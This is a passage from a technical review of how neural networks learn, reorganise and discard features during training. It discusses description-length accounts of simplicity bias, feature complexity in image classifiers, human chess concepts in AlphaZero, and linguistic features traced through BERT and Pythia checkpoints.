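where L(p) is the cost of describing the predictor, N is the number of examples, and p(y|x) is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. A predictor that is always right, and certain of it, adds nothing per label. One that is right 75% of the time, and always states that probability, adds 0.81 bits.

The predictor only has to be encoded once, but the number of bits needed to correct its errors grows with every example. A simple, inaccurate predictor can therefore compress a small data set best but a large one poorly. The table shows this for three invented predictors of the same label, each based on one feature.

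| Feature | Correct | Cost of predictor | Total for 100 examples | Total for 1,000 | Total for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 75% | 10 bits | **91** | 821 | 8,123 |
| Shape | 90% | 210 bits | 257 | **679** | 4,900 |
| Watermark | 99% | 2,210 bits | 2,218 | 2,291 | **3,018** |

Shape needs fewer total bits than colour after about 584 examples, when the bits it saves on errors offset the extra 200 bits needed to describe it. The watermark needs the fewest after about 5,150 examples. If colour were right only 60% of the time, shape would overtake it at about 400 examples.

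Marty and colleagues tested this account on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to decide whether the digit was at least 5. In one test, the digit determined the label, and its colour predicted the label 75% of the time. In another, the digit predicted the label only 85% of the time, but a watermark along the edge of the image identified which of two sources it came from. Each source paired colours and labels differently, so a network could work out the exact label from the colour and watermark together, but only if it had memorised 100 watermark patterns.

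To estimate how hard a feature is to learn, researchers trained networks on increasing numbers of examples in which only that feature predicted the label. They then added up how far the error on new examples exceeded its final level. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

They compared these predictions with small networks trained on data sets of different sizes. To find out which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy. As the data sets grew, the networks switched from colour to digit in the first test and from digit to watermark in the second. Across all the variants, the predicted and observed switching points were close, with a correlation of 0.976.

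The theory covers only predictors that use separate features, so it predicts that one predictor replaces another all at once. But the networks switched gradually, and near the switching point they used some of both.

The close agreement is also less surprising given how a feature's complexity is estimated. The estimate comes from how many examples a network needs to learn the feature on its own, and the theory uses it to predict how many examples a network needs before it prefers that feature to another. The predictions still depend on the right trade-off between complexity and errors, and the theory's trade-off worked well. But the experiment does not establish that networks minimise description length in any broader sense.

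### More data or more training

Marty and colleagues varied the number of training examples. For each number, they trained a new network until it stopped improving, so their curves do not show how a single network changed during training. In Hermann and Lampinen's runs, the features changed order during training on the same 256 examples.

We can calculate that, for those 256 examples, using the hard feature instead of the easy one saves 119 bits when the easy feature's predictivity is 0.65, but only 65 bits when it is 0.8. If the hard feature took 90 more bits to describe, it would win in the first case and lose in the second, roughly matching the observed results. Nobody has measured how many more bits the hard feature takes to describe, and the calculation does not explain why the easy feature came first during training.

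Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, varied the amount of data and the length of training separately. Each feature was a parity, which records whether a hidden half of a group of inputs contains an odd number of ones. Larger groups make the feature harder to learn. With a group of 18 inputs and 10,000 training steps, a transformer reached a test accuracy of 76% from 8,000 examples but only 50%, or chance, from 80,000. It had not fit the larger training set either. With 100,000 steps, it reached 100% from the same 80,000 examples.

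More data can therefore make a complex feature worth learning, as the description-length account predicts, but the network also needs enough training to learn it. Simpler feedforward networks did not have this problem and improved steadily with more data. The two kinds of network differed in size and several training settings, so architecture may not be the only reason for the difference.

Paren also trained both kinds of network on pairs of competing parities, one of which was right 85% of the time. With at least 80,000 examples, and more training steps for the transformer, both learned to use the better feature in every case. In another experiment, five easy features were each right 60% of the time and a sixth was always right. With 8,000 examples, both struggled to use the sixth feature if it was a parity of ten or more inputs, unless the other five were extremely simple.

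### Ten thousand features that nobody named in advance

In all these experiments, researchers chose the features before training. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), Fel, Béthune and colleagues instead extracted 10,000 features from the activations of ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Each feature is a direction in the last hidden layer, and a weighted sum of these directions approximates the layer's activations. The approximations gave the same prediction as the original activations over 99% of the time.

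Fel and colleagues grouped similar features after finding them and named some of the groups, such as sky, watermark, ears and insect legs. Using features that humans did not define in advance avoids the problem of an incomplete list, but many of these features may match nothing that people would name.

The network computes each class score y as a weighted sum of the activations in this layer, so a feature's contribution to the score is easy to calculate. Fel and colleagues define the importance of feature zᵢ as

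average of |∂y/∂zᵢ × zᵢ|

A feature's importance depends on how often it occurs and how strongly it affects the class score. If raising a feature by 1 raises the score by 2, and the feature's average value is 0.3, its importance is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

They measure complexity by how early in the network a linear probe can read the feature:

K = 1 − (1/n) Σ Iₗ

Here n is the number of layers, and Iₗ measures how well a probe on layer l predicts the feature's value in the last hidden layer. For a feature with a variance of 1, Iₗ is the share of variance that the probe explains. A feature with shares of 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1 across four layers has a complexity of 0.075, while one with shares of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 has a complexity of 0.65. Colours and lines were among the simplest features, and whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex.

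After the first epoch, the important features were not noticeably simpler than the rest. After epoch 90, the most important features were mainly simple, and complex features generally contributed little. Complex features also tended to become readable later in training, with a correlation of about 0.5 between a feature's complexity and how long it took to become readable.

The average complexity of all 10,000 features rose quickly during training and then levelled off, but the average for the most important 1% fell. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling into earlier layers, where later layers can build on them.

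A network can favor some features and still use many others. When Fel and colleagues removed the most complex features, the network's performance dropped noticeably, although most of them had little importance individually. The network seems to rely on many minor features together, so a list of only the most important ones would miss part of what it uses.

The evidence for sedimentation has another explanation. Fel and colleagues extracted a new set of features at each epoch, so the top 1% at epoch 10 may not be the same features as the top 1% at epoch 90. Individual features may have become simpler, or features that were already simple may have become more important. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that features that occur often score higher on importance, which could account for part of the pattern.

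In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026), Järve, Khajuria and colleagues address the first of these problems by matching features across checkpoints. They trained a small vision transformer for 300 epochs and extracted features from each of its 12 layers at many points in training. They treated two features as similar if both gave a similar ranking of the same images, then tracked the layer where each feature was easiest to detect.

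Features moved mainly towards earlier layers, mostly early in training. The average shift was about 2.5 layers where the movement was strongest. At any starting point, at most 4% of features moved deeper. This supports the idea that individual features become available earlier in the network, and Järve and colleagues describe it as consistent with the ResNet50 study. But they did not measure importance, so it is unclear whether the features that matter most for predictions are the ones that move. They also did not repeat the training with different starting weights.

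### Different things that get smaller

All of these changes can be described as compression, but different quantities shrink. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) studies another quantity, the number of independent directions that a network uses in its last hidden layer. The table compares these quantities with I(X;T), a layer's information about the input.

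| Study | What gets smaller | What this implies for I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|
| Hermann and Lampinen | How well a decoder can read features that lose the competition | It may fall, or the information may only become harder to read |
| Marty and colleagues | The total bits needed to describe a predictor and the labels | Nothing directly |
| Fel and colleagues | The number of layers before a linear probe can read an important feature | Nothing directly |
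| Nam and colleagues | The number of independent directions in use | Nothing certain, because one direction can hold many distinct values |

Sedimentation, the movement of a feature to an earlier layer, means only that a linear probe can now decode the feature there. The data processing inequality rules out the earlier layer gaining information from later ones.

The two kinds of compression can go in opposite directions. In the watermark test, the shortest description of a large data set relies on 100 memorised patterns. A network that switches from digits to watermarks describes the labels in fewer bits, but its layers have to keep image details it could previously have ignored.

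Nam and colleagues show that using few directions need not help a network generalise. They encoded the correct label in the first ten pixels of each training image of a handwritten digit, and a random label in the same pixels of each test image. A network with all its layers trained relied on those pixels and used only ten directions in its last hidden layer. A network with only its last layer trained used many more directions, relied on the whole image and did better on the test.

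## Human chess concepts in AlphaZero during self-play training

The image classifiers in earlier experiments learned from labels that people had chosen, which already favoured features that people recognise. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tracked human chess concepts through its training. The network came to encode many of these concepts, and its evaluation of positions varied with more of them as training went on.

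### Exact features and no human games

Chess players have named many features of a position, and programmers have turned them into formulas. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, scores a position by adding up terms such as material (the value of each side's pieces), mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and king safety. A program can compute each term exactly from the board. McGrath and colleagues used these terms and 116 features they programmed themselves, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops. They call all of these concepts.

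AlphaZero's network receives a position and the moves that led to it, and passes them through 20 blocks of layers. Each block adds a correction to the activations it receives:

z_{d+1} = z_d + f_d(z_d)

After the last block, a policy output gives a probability for each move, and a value output predicts the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). During a game, the program also searches, trying out sequences of moves and using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's preferred moves and the final result, and newer versions of the network then play the next games. McGrath and colleagues started from random weights and trained for a million steps of 4,096 positions each. They studied the network without the search.

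### A probe for every concept, block and checkpoint

For each concept c, McGrath and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on every block at many checkpoints. For numerical concepts, the probe's weights w minimise

average of (w · z_d − c)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe uses only a few activations. The researchers trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. The score for a numerical concept is r², the share of its variance that the probe explains. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing gets 0, 90% accuracy gets 0.8 and a perfect probe gets 1.

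McGrath and colleagues plotted each concept's score against depth in the network and training step, which they call a what–when–where plot. The plot includes two baselines, the raw input at depth 0 and a network with random weights at step 0. As a control, they also trained probes on random labels, and these probes scored zero everywhere.

The board position determines the value of every concept, so a rising score means only that the network has made a concept easier for a linear probe to read. McGrath and colleagues relate r² to predictive V-information, which includes only the information that a limited observer can extract. The usable information that Kleinman and colleagues measured is restricted in the same way.

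### When and where concepts become readable

Many concepts were hard to read anywhere in the network until about step 32,000. After that, scores rose steeply over the first blocks and usually levelled off after about the tenth block. A longer preprint of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), gives a figure for Stockfish's total score, which the table shows along with some exceptions to this pattern.

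| Concept | How readable it was |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | r² above 0.75 after ten blocks, from about step 64,000 |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Rose throughout the network, including the later blocks |
| Stockfish's score for threats | Rose during training, then fell as AlphaZero became stronger |
| Material | Became harder to read from later blocks after about step 100,000 |
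| Imbalance (adjustments for combinations of pieces, such as two bishops) | Readable from early blocks but not from the last |

A low probe score does not always mean that the network lacks the concept. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In the 12 where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula need not account for such captures, because its search looks further ahead when pieces are being exchanged. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the rest. The probe's errors may therefore reflect the different purposes of the two evaluations.

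High probe accuracy also does not show that a network uses a concept. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a different chess network that predicts the moves of human players at a given skill rating. The study used positions where the network blundered at the lowest rating setting but found the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 concepts were about 96% accurate on average at every setting, but the network found the best move only 14.4% of the time at ratings below 1200, compared with 89.4% at ratings from 1800 to 1999. Retraining only the final layer raised the lower figure to 82.8%. The activations at low settings therefore contained most of the information needed to find better moves, but the original final layer did not use it to choose them.

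### Predicting the network's evaluation

McGrath and colleagues' second method leaves out the activations and predicts the network's value output v directly from human concepts:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* fits weights on human concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position, and refits them at each checkpoint. In the first version, the concepts are the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives the value of each piece in pawns. After about 128,000 training steps, these values approached the ones chess players conventionally use, such as nine pawns for a queen, although no human had supplied them to AlphaZero.

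The second version used six Stockfish terms, each divided by its standard deviation so that the weights were comparable. At the start of training, no weight differed significantly from zero. Material and space (control of territory) became significant at step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility followed only after step 8,000, and their weights grew substantially from about step 32,000, when many concepts also became easier to read. Imbalance gained a small weight at step 32,000 but soon returned to almost zero.

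Significance is a low bar for saying that the network had learned a concept. The preprint dates the first use of material to step 16,000, but AlphaZero still misjudged material in complicated positions at that point, according to Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the study. Kramnik assessed games between checkpoints before seeing the other results. He thought the main improvement between steps 16,000 and 32,000 was a solid grasp of material, and the later version won all 100 games. From 32,000 to 64,000, he mainly saw better judgement of king safety, and from 64,000 to 128,000, a better sense of which attacks would succeed. One expert's opinion is limited evidence, but the order he described matches the regression results.

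This method comes closer than a probe to testing whether the network uses a concept, because it relates the concepts to the network's output. It also fits all six concepts together, so a concept that merely correlates with another, as mobility may with material, should get a weight near zero.

As with the dependence tests, this protection does not cover concepts missing from the list. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that concept-based methods like theirs detect correlation, not causation. They also warn that confounders can mislead a probe and that concepts may be entangled. A probe for mobility, for example, can do better than chance by using information about material.

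Holding the label fixed, as Penzel and colleagues did for skin lesions, would not solve this problem. A disease affects how a lesion looks, but in chess the position affects the result. When a player lost despite having extra material, their king was probably often unsafe. Among lost games, a network that used only king safety could therefore seem to use material as well.

The network's growing confidence can also affect these weights, but not in the way it affects the dependence tests. Because the formula includes tanh, the weights describe the raw score before the network squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, so saturation need not hide a concept. But if training doubled every raw score, all six weights would double, even though the network relied on the same concepts in the same proportions. This could explain some of the growth after step 32,000. The piece values are ratios, so this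 scaling would not change them.

Editing the input would give stronger evidence, and chess positions are easier to edit cleanly than photographs. For example, researchers could remove a knight and record how the network's evaluation changes. But this would not isolate the effect of material, because removing the knight might also give the remaining pieces room to move or leave the king exposed.

### What the search finds first

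AlphaZero's search may use a concept before the network encodes it. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They examined nine concepts at 21 checkpoints. For patterns that help a player connect pieces, they built boards where the program would lose unless it answered a threat as the pattern requires. They also trained probes to recognise the patterns in each layer.

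The program's play on these boards began to improve before the probes did, and the search improved before the network's own choice of moves. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search finds a concept first, and the network learns it while learning to predict the search's moves. This is consistent with the rule that a network must encode what it uses, because the early improvement comes from the search. They did not test whether failing to encode a pattern on a particular board caused a mistake on that board.

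McGrath and colleagues did not examine AlphaZero's search in this way, so their dates apply only to the network. The network and search together may have accounted for king safety earlier.

### Opening moves in training and in history

McGrath and colleagues also compared the network's opening moves with five centuries of human games. At the start of training, the network gave nearly equal probabilities to all 20 possible first moves, which is log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits of entropy. After a million steps, the average entropy had fallen to 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. In human games, the entropy rose over time. It was only 0.33 bits in recorded games from 1400 to 1800, when players overwhelmingly began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and it had reached 1.87 bits in top-level play by the end of the twentieth century.

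The network adopted popular openings quickly. Between about steps 25,000 and 60,000, the probability it gave to four common replies to the king's pawn opening rose from 20% to 80%. Many concepts became readable in the same period, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needed these concepts to recognise good openings. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it.

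Separate training runs sometimes ended with different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two runs gave one reply a probability above 85%, and two others gave the other reply a probability above 88%.

The historical comparison is loose because the human record combines the choices of many fairly expert players, while the network's record follows one player from its first random moves. The entropy measures only the choice of opening move, and a network might need more features to reject a bad move than to treat all moves alike, so the fall in entropy is not evidence of concentration.

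### Do human concepts fade?

In the value regression, AlphaZero resembles the melanoma networks more than the toy network, because the number of Stockfish terms with significant weight rose during training, from none to two and then to at least five of the six. As with the melanoma network trained from scratch, the count could hardly have fallen, because a network with random weights is unlikely to evaluate positions by king safety.

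Imbalance is the best candidate for a concept the network learned to ignore. Its weight rose slightly and briefly during training, and by the last block a linear probe could no longer detect the concept. McGrath and colleagues consider this consistent with imbalance playing no direct part in the evaluation.

Material also became harder to read from the later blocks, although the network still used it. The decline began after about step 100,000, around the time the piece values were settling near their conventional levels. A network can make a concept harder to recover by blending it into a larger score. Suppose the last block held only the sum of material and everything else that matters, with the two parts independent and equally variable. A probe could explain only half of the variance in material, even though every change in material would still change the evaluation.

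The probe score for threats may also have fallen because Stockfish's formula is a simplified human definition, and a stronger network may evaluate threats in a way that no longer matches it. A falling score could mean that the network has stopped using a concept, blended it with others, improved on it, or encoded it in a way that only a nonlinear probe can detect. None of these changes requires a fall in I(X;T).

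The layer where a concept is easiest to read may depend on when a player needs it. In Hex, patterns that could win the game immediately were most readable in the final layers, and those useful only later in the middle layers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) also reports distinct phases of computation across the layers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a fully trained transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, were often 80% to 85% accurate in early layers but typically only 50% to 65% accurate by layer 15 of 18. The researchers conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking. There is reason to doubt this, because probe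 accuracy could also fall if late layers combine human concepts into a choice of move. Jiao and colleagues found no such decline between Maia-2's two transformer blocks, although that network is much shallower and learned from human games.

### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's later blocks either choose moves or compute features that are not on the researchers' list of human concepts. They also broke the activations down into components without naming any concepts first, but most components in the later layers remained unexplained.

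Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. In each, they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines that it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the activations, with as few nonzero entries as possible, that satisfied

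v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

at each step t, where z⁺ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ from a rejected one. Such a direction might represent a reason for the plan.

Many directions of this kind are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They first trained an earlier checkpoint on example positions for a concept and tested whether it then agreed with the final network more often on new examples. They also required that the earlier checkpoint had initially chosen the same move as the final network less than 20% of the time, which removed 97.6% of the concepts. Of the remaining concepts, they discarded 27.1% because activations from human games could reconstruct the direction about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

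To decide which layers to search, the researchers counted how many independent directions the activations occupied. In the last layer before the network splits into separate outputs, activations from AlphaZero's games occupied 8,269 of a possible 16,384 directions, and those from human games occupied 7,857. The raw positions occupied nearly the same number of directions, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games, so the network seems to draw more distinctions among positions from its own games. However, the count treats weak directions the same as strong ones. It also comes from a finished network, so it does not show whether the number of directions grew or shrank during training.

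Schut and colleagues then gave puzzles based on the new concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters solved one set, studied AlphaZero's solutions to it, and then solved a new set based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

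Together, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before studying the solutions and 47% afterwards. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provoked a small weakness near the enemy king that made a later queen sacrifice work, while a grandmaster chose a more natural developing move.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it involved so few people. They also note that the first puzzles may just have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions could separate this effect from learning a particular concept.

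## Linguistic features in language models from the first checkpoint to the last

A language model learns to predict missing or following tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in text that nobody has labelled for grammar. As with AlphaZero, researchers can test whether training leads the network to encode features that people had already named, such as parts of speech. They have found that much of grammar can be read from the network within the first few percent of training, and that the network keeps reorganising how it encodes grammar long afterwards. Some measures of compression fall late in training, but none of the studies shows language models coming to use fewer linguistic features.

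### Nine linguistic tasks in BERT

Early studies found that language models learn features in a rough order. In 2019, Saphra and Lopez found that a language model encoded parts of speech before topics, according to *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023). Later studies of the transformers ALBERT and RoBERTa found that grammar became readable faster than world knowledge or reasoning.

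Müller-Eberstein and colleagues studied BERT, a transformer trained mainly to fill in hidden tokens. They used public checkpoints from five training runs with different starting weights, each 2 million steps long. At the earliest trained checkpoint, step 20,000, the models already scored close to their final level on many tasks, so the researchers retrained the early part of each run and saved 29 more checkpoints.

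Researchers trained linear probes for nine tasks at each checkpoint. Scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, within the first 0.5% of training, and then diverged.

| Task | After step 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech, topic | Already above 90% of the final score |
| Grammatical dependencies, coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing) | Rose slowly until about step 100,000 |
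| Names of people, places and organisations | Still rising after step 100,000 |
| Sentiment, whether one sentence follows from another | A further small rise after step 100,000 |

Semantic tags followed the pattern of parts of speech, with more variation. Question answering stayed mostly near chance because it was too hard for a linear probe. Much of the later improvement came from open-ended categories, such as nouns and people's names, while pronouns and determiners had settled early.

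Probes for parts of speech scored over 60% even on untrained networks, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also measured codelength, the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations:

L = (bits to describe the probe) + Σ −log₂ p(label | activations)

This is the same kind of two-part codelength that Marty and colleagues used to explain simplicity bias. Suppose that probes at two checkpoints both identify nouns among 10,000 words with 95% accuracy, and that correcting each probe's errors takes about 2,900 bits. If the first probe takes 5,000 bits to describe and the second takes 2,000, the total codelength falls from 7,900 to 4,900 bits with no change in accuracy.

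For parts of speech, codelength kept falling after accuracy had levelled off, which means that a simpler probe could extract the information. But codelength measures how much the labels can be compressed given the layer, not how much the layer compresses the input, so I(X;T) need not fall. The number of linguistic features that probes could read well was also growing.

The directions that held the information also kept changing. Each probe picks out a few directions in the activations, and Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured the angle between these directions at successive checkpoints. An angle of 0° means the directions are the same, and 90° means they have nothing in common. The angle was about 45° during the steep phase and still 5° to 20° at the end of training. Between runs with different starting weights, it was always above 80°, although the information was in similar layers.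 Related tasks shared more of their directions during the steep phase than before or after it.

### Features that the next token does not need

A probe can also find features that seem useless for the training task. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain how these arise in models trained to predict the next token. A feature may help predict the next token, which they call direct learning. It may help predict tokens further ahead, because the model can use activations from earlier positions when it processes later ones. Or it may be useful only elsewhere in the text, but the model computes it at every position because all positions share the same weights.

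The researchers tested this on a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, yet probes could still read their contents better than chance, though less well than the contents of relevant squares. To find out why, the researchers repeated the training, split every weight update into three parts, one for each explanation, and added up how far each part moved a feature towards its final form. For the irrelevant squares, the direct part made no clear difference (95% interval −4.7 to 2.7), but the contributions from later moves (0.6 to 3.1) and shared weights (2.9 to 9.9) were both positive.

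Small models trained on children's stories acquired parts of speech and dependencies mainly through direct learning. Blocking the influence of later tokens raised the prediction error from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes detected grammar about as well as before.

These results complicate the prediction that a network will discard irrelevant information. Much of what the network keeps for later tokens looks superfluous if the label is only the next token, but it is relevant if the label is all the text that follows. Shared weights can also preserve a feature even where it has no use.

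### Extracting features before naming them

Probes can find only the features that researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder reverses the procedure, like the feature extraction that Fel and colleagues applied to images. It is a small network that researchers train on a layer's activations, in these steps:

1. They run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activations x of one layer.
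2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature activations, f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc).
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from this list, x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.
4. Training reduces the error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations, so most features are zero for any given token.
5. People or another language model read the passages where a feature is most active and give it a name.

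Each feature has its own column in the decoder, which is the direction it adds to the activations. If a feature has an activation of 3 and its column is (0.2, −0.1), it adds (0.6, −0.3). The feature's name only describes some examples and does not define the feature the way a formula defines a lesion's asymmetry.

Two autoencoders trained on different checkpoints produce two lists with no built-in correspondence. A crosscoder instead learns one list for several checkpoints at once. Each checkpoint c has its own encoder and decoder weights, but all share the same feature activations:

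f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc^c x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec^c f + b_dec^c

The penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the length of its decoder column at every checkpoint. If a feature does not help to rebuild the activations of a checkpoint, training shrinks its column there towards zero. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm compares the lengths:

‖W_dec,i²‖ / (‖W_dec,i¹‖ + ‖W_dec,i²‖)

The superscripts 1 and 2 number the checkpoints. A value near 0 means feature i belongs to the first checkpoint, near 1 to the second, and near 0.5 to both. The value measures how strongly the network encodes a feature, not whether the network uses it.

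The indirect effect measures use. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) apply it to subject–verb agreement, where a network has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The teachers near the desk". They start from

m = log p(wrong word) − log p(correct word)

and define the indirect effect as m with the feature set to zero, minus m without that change. Suppose the network gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.2, so m is −1.1. If removing a plural feature makes both probabilities 0.4, m rises to 0 and the indirect effect is 1.1. A positive value means that the feature helped. For speed, Bayazit and colleagues estimate these effects from gradients instead of removing every feature in turn, so the results are approximations to interventions.

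Each checkpoint's share of a feature's total effect is then calculated from absolute values, so it does not show whether the feature helped or did harm. A feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets a share of 0.5 at each, the same as a feature that helps equally at both.

### From word endings to grammatical roles

Bayazit and colleagues studied Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, three models with about a billion weights each. They chose checkpoints around large changes in accuracy or activations and extracted 16,384 features from the middle layer.

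Pythia's accuracy on grammatical agreement in English rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. At 1 billion tokens, the important features included detectors for particular word pieces, such as "-ans" and "-ists". By 4 billion, there was a feature for plural nouns that refer to people. Accuracy then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion tokens, but new features continued to appear. One of these responds to prepositions, and 99% of its effect came at the final checkpoint.

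Testing only whether Pythia used the subject's number would probably have given the same result at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. The extracted features show that the network changed how it computes agreement. They do not show that it used fewer features, because Bayazit and colleagues examined a fixed number of the most important ones at each checkpoint.

In BLOOM, early features often applied to a single language, such as one for main verbs in English. Later ones covered several, such as one for relative pronouns in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish. The top ten features for number agreement overlapped more between languages at the end of training than at 6 billion tokens, especially for languages in Latin script, although their overlap dipped slightly at first. Many of the features Hindi shared with the other languages were for punctuation. Merging language-specific features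 into common ones would be a form of concentration, but the overlap of ten features per language is weak evidence that this happened.

### A turning point near step 1,000

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed features more closely in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000, of two Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights.

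Some features existed in the untrained network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. Features also changed direction so sharply at that point that their earlier and later directions were almost unrelated. Pythia processes about 2 million tokens per step, so step 1,000 comes after about 2 billion tokens, within the period when Bayazit and colleagues saw agreement accuracy rise.

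More complex features tended to peak later. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time, which explains only about a tenth of the variation. The order was clearer when features were categorized by rules. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that detect a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

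They also examined subject-verb agreement in sentences like the one about teachers and a desk. Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of the phrase between noun and verb. Three features in turn had the largest estimated effect. Removing a few tens of features was enough to disrupt performance on the task, and a few tens alone could recover it.

Ge and colleagues call the period before the turning point a statistical learning phase. The model's predictions quickly came to match how often each token occurs and how often one token follows another, and its error approached the lowest possible using those frequencies alone. In the feature-learning phase that followed, the model had to extract more from the context to improve further.

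They describe these phases as deeply consistent with the fitting and compression phases of information bottleneck theory, but they did not estimate I(X;T). Their closest measurement is the share of a dimension that each feature occupies:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the feature's decoder column and Ŵᵢ is the same column scaled to length 1. Two features of length 1 at right angles have a D of 1 each. If they point the same way, each has a D of ½, so together they fill one dimension. The total D over all features fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. The information bottleneck predicts fitting first and compression later, so this fall and rise is poor evidence for it.

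An earlier study, *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), found a more gradual process. Features for a particular token, such as "century", were present from the start, while features for a concept, such as user authentication, formed gradually. The token features were present so early partly because an untrained model already gives each token its own random vector, so all occurrences of "century" start with similar activations.

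To measure how well formed a feature was, Xu and colleagues took the passages that activated it most at the end of training. They computed how similar the activations for those passages were at every earlier checkpoint, compared with random passages. Because the passages were chosen by their final activations, this measure would probably rise somewhat towards the end of training for any feature. That selection does not explain why concept-level features started lower than token-level ones, so this difference is the stronger result.

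The two studies do not directly conflict, because a feature can begin to form around step 1,000 and take most of training to finish. Ge and colleagues found that some features form abruptly and others gradually. Xu and colleagues also found that features kept changing direction after their meaning had settled, as Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found for BERT's linguistic subspaces.

### Features that last

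In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) argue that a small group of early features matters most. They studied Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights at seven checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000. They trained separate autoencoders for four layers at each checkpoint and matched features that responded to the same tokens. They counted a feature as persistent if it was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, and found 51 such features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one.

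By step 1,000, 73% of the persistent features in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one were present. The definition of a persistent feature favours early ones, because a feature that appears after step 40,000 cannot be stable at four checkpoints. Under a stricter definition, which requires a feature to be present at all six checkpoints, all 37 features existed by step 1,000. This is true by definition, because step 1,000 is the first checkpoint, so it does not support Stecher and colleagues' claim that the stricter definition strengthens the result.

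To test how much the network depends on these features, they removed the whole group from all four layers at once and measured the rise in prediction error in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). They did the same for broad features that had not persisted and for narrow features that were active about equally often.

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | +0.90 | +0.52 |
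| Broad but not persistent | +0.57 | +0.14 |
| Narrow | −0.01 | +0.24 |

Persistent features mattered most in both models. The first two groups differ clearly in the larger model, but their 95% intervals overlap widely in the smaller one (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90). Removing features one at a time did not reveal a difference between broad and narrow ones.

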